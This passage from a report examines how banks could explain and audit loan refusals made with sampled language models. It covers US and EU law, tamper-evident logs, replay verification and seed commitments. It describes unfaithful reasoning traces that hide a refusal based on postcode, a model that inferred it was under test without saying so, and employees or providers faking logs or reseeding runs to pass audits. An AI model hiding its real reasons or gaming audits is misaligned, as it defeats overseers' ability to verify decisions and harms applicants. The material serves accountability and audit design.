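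A language model has no such table of points. Regulation B classes every system as "judgmental" unless it is a credit scoring system developed and validated statistically, so a general-purpose language model probably counts as judgmental. For these systems, the commentary requires the stated reasons to relate to the factors that the person making the decision actually reviewed. If a bank employee weighs the model's recommendation and refuses the loan because of the income figure, the employee's reason belongs in the letter. If the employee accepts whatever the model recommends, no person has really reviewed the factors, and the commentary gives little guidance on what reasons to state.

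### The withdrawn circulars

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, once gave more direct answers. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it concluded that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately, and that not understanding their own system is no defence. It also warned that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate the model, so lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate.

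Circular 2023-03 dealt with lenders that pick a reason from the sample forms in Regulation B. In one example, an algorithm refuses an applicant because of their profession, but the lender's letter cites insufficient income. The CFPB thought this would probably break the law. The bank could be in the same position if its model's output listed income as the reason but something else caused the refusal.

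The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a Federal Register (2025) notice. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* list still showed them as withdrawn in June 2026. It explained that it wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, that it was cutting back its enforcement, and that it did not think anyone's reliance on the old guidance justified keeping it. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" because it was still reviewing the documents.

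The CFPB's withdrawal of the circulars left the Act, Regulation B and the official commentary in place, and the agency did not find that lenders may give inaccurate reasons. Applicants can still sue under the Act. According to the notice, other federal agencies and the states share much of the CFPB's enforcement work. But the bank is less likely to face action from the CFPB, and the applicant can no longer cite the circulars as the agency's current view.

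### The procedure "actually applied" in the EU

If the bank were in the EU, the applicant could turn to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what this means in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The case began when an automated credit assessment prevented a customer from getting a mobile phone contract. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*.

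The court held that the organisation must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over a complex formula or algorithm is not enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. An organisation that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

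With a points-based system, the bank could tell the applicant exactly how much more income would have led to approval. A sampled model has no such threshold, so the bank could report only how much a higher income would have lowered the refusal rate, say from 86% to 30%.

It is also unclear whether the random draw is part of the procedure that the bank must explain. There is a good argument that it is, because the court connected the right to an explanation with the right to contest the decision, and an applicant would surely want to know that the same application sometimes succeeds. But the court also asked for a concise and intelligible explanation, and a bank might treat the draw as a technical detail. The ruling concerned a credit assessment and did not address a system that can give different answers to the same application.

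This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not apply if a bank employee's involvement in the decision is more than a formality. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the same court treated a credit agency's automated score as a decision in itself if the lender relies heavily on it. The right could therefore apply at a bank whose staff nearly always follow the model's recommendation.

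### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. It has separate rules for keeping logs and for explaining decisions. The "provider" is the organisation that develops the system or puts it into service under its own name, and the "deployer" is the one that uses it. A bank that builds its own loan system around a rented language model could be both.

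| Article | Requirement | Applies to credit systems from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | The deployer keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | The deployer explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but see below |

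All four rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed the first three because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A bank that refuses a loan today therefore has no duty under the AI Act to keep a log of the run.

The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The amendment did not postpone it, so it appears to have applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply to credit systems until December 2027. One could argue that the right already exists because the Act's list of high-risk uses has always included credit assessment, or that no credit system is legally high-risk until the classification takes effect.

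Another amended provision supports the second view for systems already in use. For a system that entered service before the date the high-risk rules apply, the Act covers the operator only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. This exemption is from the whole Act, so it seems to include Article 86. A bank that introduced its loan system in 2026 might therefore owe no explanation under the Act for years. Whether it does could depend on whether replacing the language model inside the system counts as a significant design change.

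Once Article 86 applies, it will mainly matter for decisions in which an employee plays a real part. The European Commission's *Article 86* limits the right to an explanation to cases where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and the GDPR covers many fully automated decisions. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also gives borrowers a right to an explanation when a credit assessment involves automated processing, and member states must apply the directive from 20 November 2026.

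The article requires "clear and meaningful explanations" but doesn't define them. According to *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, an explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. The bank's letter might fail that test even if it was accurate. An applicant who read it could find a better-paid job, apply again and be refused because of their credit history, which the first letter never mentioned.

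### Why a log is not an explanation

A bank could meet all of the AI Act's logging rules and still be unable to explain why it refused a loan. Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system. It doesn't mention giving reasons to an individual, and it lists a log's contents in detail only for biometric identification. Even a log that included the model's stated reason for a refusal would not establish the actual reason.

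The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep automatically generated logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", so the duty would probably not cover a raw reasoning trace that the model's maker withholds from the bank. If the bank is the provider of the loan system, the model's maker may have no duty under these articles to keep the trace either.

US law has no rule specifically for AI logs, but Regulation B requires lenders to keep certain records for 25 months after notifying an applicant of their decision. These include the application, the statement of reasons, and any other recorded information the lender used to evaluate the application. A reasoning trace arguably counts as such information, because the model uses it to produce the recommendation. If so, a US lender should still have the trace when an applicant complains after eight months. An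 EU bank could have deleted its logs by then, because it has to keep them for only six months unless another law requires longer.

Such records matter more for a sampled model than for a points-based system. A bank that loses the record of a points-based decision can recalculate the reasons if it still has the application and the scoring table. Rerunning a language model can produce different reasons, so without the original log the bank can't tell which reason the model gave this applicant.

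### US banking guidance excludes language models

Banking supervisors' main guidance on models does not cover how a bank should test such a system. The Federal Reserve and two other federal banking regulators issued that guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), on 17 April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011 and 2021. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates.

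The definition excludes simple arithmetic, and it also excludes deterministic rule-based processes and software if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies their design or use. A rule that refuses anyone under 18 would clearly be outside the guidance, but one that refuses anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of their income might be inside it if the bank derived the 40% from a statistical study of defaults.

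A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI for a different reason: these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators still expect a bank to use its own risk management and governance practices to choose suitable controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. The guidance does cover other AI models. If the bank's language model reads a conventional credit score as part of the application, the guidance covers the system that produced the score but not the language model that made the recommendation.

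The boundary may be hard to apply because the guidance doesn't define generative AI. Zhang and Chu's mortgage test, for instance, used a language model's scores without generating any text, which makes it much closer to an ordinary statistical classifier than to a chatbot. A bank could argue for or against calling such a system generative AI.

Even for models it covers, the guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for not following it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

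Its tests would also probably not reveal the bank's problem. Outcomes analysis, one of the main checks it describes, compares a model's output with what later happened, such as whether borrowers repaid. A model could do well on this test while giving a different reason for refusal on every run. The regulators also plan a request for information on banks' use of AI, but this would only gather comments and would not establish what a bank has to explain.

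### When a rerun gives another reason

The rules on explanation all concern a past decision. The US Act refers to the action "taken", Article 86 to the decision taken, and the CJEU to principles "actually applied". On one reading, the rerun is therefore a separate event that has no bearing on whether the bank's letter was accurate. Human loan officers also differ in their reasons, and if one refuses an application because of income, the letter doesn't become false because a colleague would have stressed credit history.

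A different reason on a second run doesn't invalidate the first one. If the model's traces are faithful, some of its refusals are based on income and others on credit history, and a letter giving the reason from the logged run would be correct in both cases.

The other reading starts from the requirement of accuracy, which means the bank must have given the reason that actually led to the refusal. The bank's only evidence of that reason is a sentence the model wrote, and hint experiments have shown that models often leave out what changed their answer. Suppose the model refused because of the applicant's postcode and then wrote whichever ordinary justification it happened to sample. In reruns, it would sometimes cite income and sometimes credit history, just as it would if the traces were faithful. The bank therefore can't use reruns or the log to determine whether its letter was accurate.

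The second reading fits the wording of the law better, because a reason that the model wrote but did not act on isn't a reason for the action taken. It doesn't demand certainty, though. Civil courts in the US generally ask whether something is more likely than not, and the bank can test its stated reason against that standard by changing the income figure and rerunning the model many times:

| Refusals per 100 runs, original application | Refusals per 100 runs, higher income | Share of the original refusals in which income made the difference |
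|---|---|---|
| 86 | 30 | 65% to 81% |
| 86 | 60 | 30% to 47% |

The ranges come from the same reasoning as for the rejected job candidate. In the first row, refusals fall by 56, so income must have made the difference in at least 56 of the 86 refusals. It cannot have done so in more than 70, because only 70 of the runs with a higher income end in approval. The bank could say that income probably decided the refusal in the first row but probably did not decide the one in the second.

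But a factor can be a principal reason for a refusal even when improving it alone would change little. This happens if the applicant's income and credit history were each bad enough for a refusal. The bank would then need to test the two together, and an accurate letter might have to mention both. The points method in the commentary avoids this problem because it ranks factors by how far each falls short, regardless of whether the applicant would otherwise have passed.

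The outcome of a dispute may depend on who has to produce this evidence. In the US, an applicant who sues would normally have to prove that the bank's reason was wrong, probably using logs and test results from the bank. The GDPR requires an organisation to be able to show that it handles personal data transparently, so an EU bank is in a weaker position if it can produce only the model's own text. Neither C-203/22 nor any of the rules above addresses a reason that changes on a rerun, and the question appears to be open in both the US and the EU.

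To run the income test, the bank needs the model version it used when it refused the loan, but the provider may have withdrawn that version by the time the applicant complains.

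## Logging and exact replay: what a better record can establish

A bank that can no longer rerun the model has to rely on the records it made when it refused the loan. Most proposals for better records help an auditor establish what happened in a run, but fewer help establish what caused it or whether it would happen again.

### Logs that are hard to alter

A basic improvement is a log in which later changes are easy to detect. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses language models to look for hazards in engineered systems. For every run, the tool saves the model, temperature, seed and code version. For every call to the model, it saves the time, the number of tokens, and a hash of the prompt and of the response. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text. Changing one character of the text produces a different hash, and nobody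 knows a practical way to write another text with the same hash.

By default, the tool keeps only the hashes, which limits how much confidential material it stores. A bank using this default could show that a trace it had kept elsewhere was the original, but it could not recover a lost trace from its hash.

The hashes need protection too, because anyone who can rewrite a log can calculate new hashes to match. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), an article about overseeing automated decisions, proposes that organisations publish a cryptographic commitment for each decision. A common way to make one is to add a long random key to the text before hashing it. If an organisation hashed the decision without a key, anyone could work it out by hashing "approve" and "refuse" and seeing which matched the published hash.

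Kroll and colleagues compare a commitment to a sealed envelope. The commitment reveals nothing about its contents, but the bank can't replace them. To open it, the bank hands over the text and the key, and anyone can check that they match the commitment. If the bank can't produce them, the auditor knows something is wrong but not what, and an oversight body might assume the worst.

Such a log can show that the bank hasn't changed its account of the refusal since logging it, but not that the model wrote the trace, because an employee could have typed the trace and committed to it immediately.

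### Structured records of claims and evidence

A page of reasoning is also slow to check. In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) propose a fixed format for recording it. Each record contains a claim, the kind of reasoning it needs, the evidence, the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim, the tests, anything missing, and a verdict. The system must write such a record before it can save a memory or approve a plan.

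They illustrate this with a flood rescue. A model confidently predicts that a plan will succeed, but other scores show that the evidence doesn't support the prediction, so the system postpones the plan and requests a drone observation. It adds a correction to the record without deleting the original claim, then approves a different route.

For the refused loan, a record might contain the claim that the applicant's income is too low, the income figure, and the result of comparing it with the lending policy. An auditor could search thousands of these records for refusals with no evidence. Chang and Chang compare the format to a flight recorder. They don't expect the format to make the model more accurate, and they have not yet tested a complete system that uses it.

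Fields filled in by a language model are still only stated reasons. The tests can be more informative if they control what happens next. If ordinary code blocks every plan that fails a test, a failed test is part of why the plan was blocked.

### How exact replay works

An auditor who wants to know whether the model produced the logged text can try to replay the run, which requires making the same random draws. Many servers don't lay the probabilities end to end as in the earlier refund example. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, explain that vLLM and most other modern serving programs use the Gumbel-max method, because it is faster on GPUs. The software uses the seed to generate a random number $g_i$ for each token, then picks the token with the largest total

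$$z_i + T g_i$$

where $z_i$ is the token's score and $T$ is the temperature. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, which makes each token's chance of having the largest total equal to its softmax probability. To generate one, the software can draw $u$ between 0 and 1 and calculate $-\ln(-\ln u)$. At a temperature of zero the noise disappears, so the token with the highest score always wins.

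Here is one step for the customer-support system at a temperature of 1, with invented draws:

| Token | Score | Draw $u$ | Noise $g$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up | 2.5 | 0.30 | −0.186 | 2.314 |
| Escalate | 1.35 | 0.68 | 0.953 | 2.303 |
| Ask | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.367 | 1.367 |
| Deny | −1.0 | 0.90 | 2.250 | 1.250 |

"Look up" wins by 0.012. A replay with the same seed and scores gives the same totals and therefore the same token. But the next BF16 number below 2.5 is about 2.484. If rounding during the replay lowers the score for "look up" by that one step, its total falls to 2.299 and "escalate" wins. The rest of the replay then continues from different text.

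These two tokens had quite different probabilities, 64% and 20%. With sampling on, the noise can produce a near tie even when the scores differ, so an auditor can't predict from the probabilities alone which steps are fragile.

Batch-invariant kernels prevent such rounding differences on a given machine, but they are somewhat slower. Qin and colleagues point out that the software that schedules requests and reuses stored work must also give the kernels the same input. *LLM-42* describes an alternative that generates text with the usual fast kernels, checks it with a repeatable calculation, and regenerates from any point where the two disagree.

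An auditor can avoid regenerating most of an agent's text. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) presents a tool for finding which step caused an agent to fail. The tool stores the output of every model call and plays these outputs back to restore the situation before any step. When it calls the model again, it reports how often the agent takes the same action, because hosted models don't reliably give the same output for the same input. A model running locally with a fixed seed, handling one request at a time, did replay exactly.

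### Checking a run without reproducing it

Karvonen and colleagues developed a check that tolerates small rounding differences. The verifier, who has a trusted copy of the model, runs the recorded prompt and answer through it in a single pass. This gives the model's token scores at each position, based on the recorded text up to that point. The verifier then adds the noise from the recorded seed to these scores and compares the highest-scoring token with the recorded one.

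A mismatch doesn't spread, because the next position again uses the recorded text. In tests on three open-weight models, more than 98% of tokens matched when the provider had used the claimed set-up. If 2% of tokens mismatched independently, a full replay would reproduce a 300-token trace exactly only about 0.2% of the time, but the same trace could easily pass this check.

The size of each mismatch shows whether rounding could explain it. If the log of the refund case contained "escalate", its total would be only 0.012 below that of the verifier's choice, a gap that rounding could plausibly cause. If the log contained "deny", the gap would be 1.06, which is far too large for rounding. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest runs on various machines.

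This was enough to detect a model compressed to four bits, or the wrong seed, within about 100 to 500 tokens. Detecting eight-bit compression of only the stored results of earlier tokens took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For the largest model, the average gap did not reliably reveal a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest runs came from different types of GPU. An auditor can therefore be fairly confident of catching a substituted model, but less confident of catching a slightly different setting.

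Other methods have the provider save a compressed sample of the model's internal numbers. One by Karvonen and colleagues can detect four-bit compression from two tokens. But a dishonest provider could write any text by hand, run it through the model, and save the matching numbers. The check that uses the seed is harder to cheat, because every recorded token must also be the one the seed would select. Someone who rewrote a sentence in the trace would probably leave several tokens with gaps too large for rounding to explain.

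Rinberg and colleagues propose a similar check for routine use. The provider logs every input and output with the model release, code version and seed, and a separate server rechecks a random sample. Random sampling works best for faults that affect many runs. Karvonen and colleagues mention one such fault, a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. Rechecking 1% of runs would miss a single altered record 99% of the time, so an auditor investigating one refusal would need to check that specific run.

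All these checks require the verifier to have the model's weights. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could show that the provider ran the model correctly without revealing the weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite estimates of about 23 days to prepare the commitments and 18 days to produce the proofs for 2,000 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model.

### Committing to the seed in advance

The log of a genuine run can still mislead if the bank discarded other runs. In the loan example, the model approves the application 14% of the time. An employee who wanted to help a friend could try new seeds until the model approved, which would take about seven runs on average, and keep only the last log. That log would pass every check above. The employee could also discard any trace that mentioned the applicant's postcode.

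Kroll and colleagues described this problem for random programs. Any result that some draw could have produced looks valid, and a computer can try thousands of draws in minutes. Their solution is to calculate all the draws from one seed that nobody involved can control. For each decision, the bank could make the seed by combining a secret number it had committed to in advance, a number the applicant wrote on the form, the applicant's identification number, and a random number from a trusted outside source. Afterwards, the bank would reveal its secret number, and an auditor could check it against the commitment and recalculate the seed. Kroll and colleagues worked out their proposal for the US visa lottery, where some applicants suspected favouritism.

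With a language model, the bank would also have to commit to the model, the settings and the prompt. Otherwise it could get a new result from the same seed by rewording the prompt. Even then, the bank would have some choice wherever two tokens were nearly tied. If the verifier would accept either token at six such points in a trace, the bank could choose among as many as 64 versions. Fully deterministic serving would remove that choice.

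One committed seed gives only one run, which can't show how often the model would refuse. The bank could commit to ten seeds and log all ten runs, which would give a rough estimate of that rate at the time of the decision, before the provider could withdraw the model. The bank would also need to fix in advance which run determines the decision.

Kroll and colleagues call their goal procedural regularity, meaning that the organisation applies the same announced procedure to everyone. They stress that this doesn't make the procedure a good one. A model that refused people because of their postcode could still meet the standard of procedural regularity if its random seed was properly chosen.

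### Recomputing what happened inside the model

Stored tokens can also help an investigator look for causes. Anyone with the weights can feed the recorded text back into the model and recompute, apart from small rounding differences, its activations, which are the numbers that pass between its layers. They need the complete text, including any hidden instructions and the raw trace, but not the seed, because the tokens already record the result of every draw.

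Tokens take much less space to store than activations. A model may use 4,096 numbers or more per token at each layer, which take at least 8 kilobytes in a 16-bit format, while the token itself takes a few bytes. If someone also preserves the weights, investigators could even examine an old decision with tools that don't exist yet.

Recomputing the activations repeats the calculation without explaining it. MYCIN's history tree named the rules that led to a conclusion, but activations are long lists of unlabelled numbers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues try to translate activations into text. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from that description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have carried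 much of the activation's information.

This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, but the method still found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested and had not written this down. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that even individual neurons can help an auditor find hidden behaviours in a retrained model. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but worse than classifiers trained to do so.

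Information can be present in a model without affecting its decision. The translations sometimes included a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from the context. If a translation of the loan run mentioned the applicant's gender, that would suggest the model had inferred it, but not that it had used it in the decision. To test whether it had, an investigator would have to alter the relevant activations and generate the decision many times.

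*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift in the Anthropic team's work, from mainly trying to explain networks completely towards safety work that could pay off within 6 to 18 months. The team is making this change partly because newer models write down less of their reasoning. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An auditor could use a translation to decide what to test, but shouldn't give it to an applicant as the reason for a refusal.

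### What customers can't record

A bank that rents a model from a leading company can do little of this. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights of small networks that screen requests for radiotherapy plans. It identified the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks, but recognised only 2 of 5 unflawed ones as correct.

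Other researchers could repeat Nusrat and Nusrat's study but could not replay its runs, because the two had very limited access to the model doing the auditing. They could inspect every weight of the networks under audit, but they couldn't set the auditing model's sampling options. They reached that model through a general name, not a dated version, so their results describe it as Anthropic served it on 2 November 2026. The interface reported the length of the model's reasoning but not the text. It also added its own material to every session, including the date and the account's e-mail address.

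Customers of open-weight models can check a provider's answers themselves. Karvonen and colleagues sent temperature-zero requests to companies hosting Llama 3.1 8B and compared the answers with those from their own copy of the model. For a closed model, the provider would have to do the check or give an independent auditor access to the weights and seeds.

### Letting written rules make the decision

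The bank could use the language model only to extract facts from the application and then apply written rules to make the decision, rather than sampling a decision and recording it more thoroughly. Atkinson proposes a related design, in which a language model extracts the facts and the fixed network from the student-advice study chooses the action. The study took its facts directly from a clean dataset, so it didn't test the extraction.

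*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) uses a small model to estimate the probabilities of "yes", "no" and "defer", and applies the decision thresholds outside the model. Suppose the probabilities are 0.62, 0.25 and 0.13, and the threshold for each is 0.7. No option reaches its threshold, so the case goes to a person. The log contains the probabilities, the thresholds and the model version, so an auditor can see why the case went to a person and that a threshold of 0.6 would have produced a "yes". The auditor can't tell from the log why the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.62. On 44,597 test cases, the model's most probable label was correct 82.6% of the time.

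With written rules, the bank can give an accurate reason for the last step. For example, a rule might refuse anyone whose repayments exceed 40% of their income. But the facts the model extracts for the rule can still vary between runs. Suppose an applicant's repayments are €1,300 a month, and the payslip shows €3,000 in basic pay and €400 in overtime. Repayments are 43% of income without the overtime and 38% with it. If the model leaves out the overtime in 90% of runs, the bank refuses the same application in those runs and not in the other 10%.

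This variation is easier to deal with than variation in reasons. The log can include the income figure and the line of the payslip it came from, so the applicant can point out the missing €400. The bank can also settle the matter for all applicants by stating in its policy that regular overtime counts as income.

Repeating the extraction helps less. If the bank ran it five times and sent any disagreement to an employee, it would catch this case only about 41% of the time. The bank would also miss any misreading the model repeated in all five runs. Adding an extraction step can make the final answer less consistent, as happened when GPT-5 translated logic problems before trying to prove them.

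The approach works best when the rules use facts that someone can check against a document. Some lending policies require judgements, such as whether an applicant's employment is stable. If the model extracts "employment: unstable" and a rule then refuses the loan, the rule is easy to explain, but the model has effectively made the decision. The bank would still have to find out why the model classified the employment as unstable.
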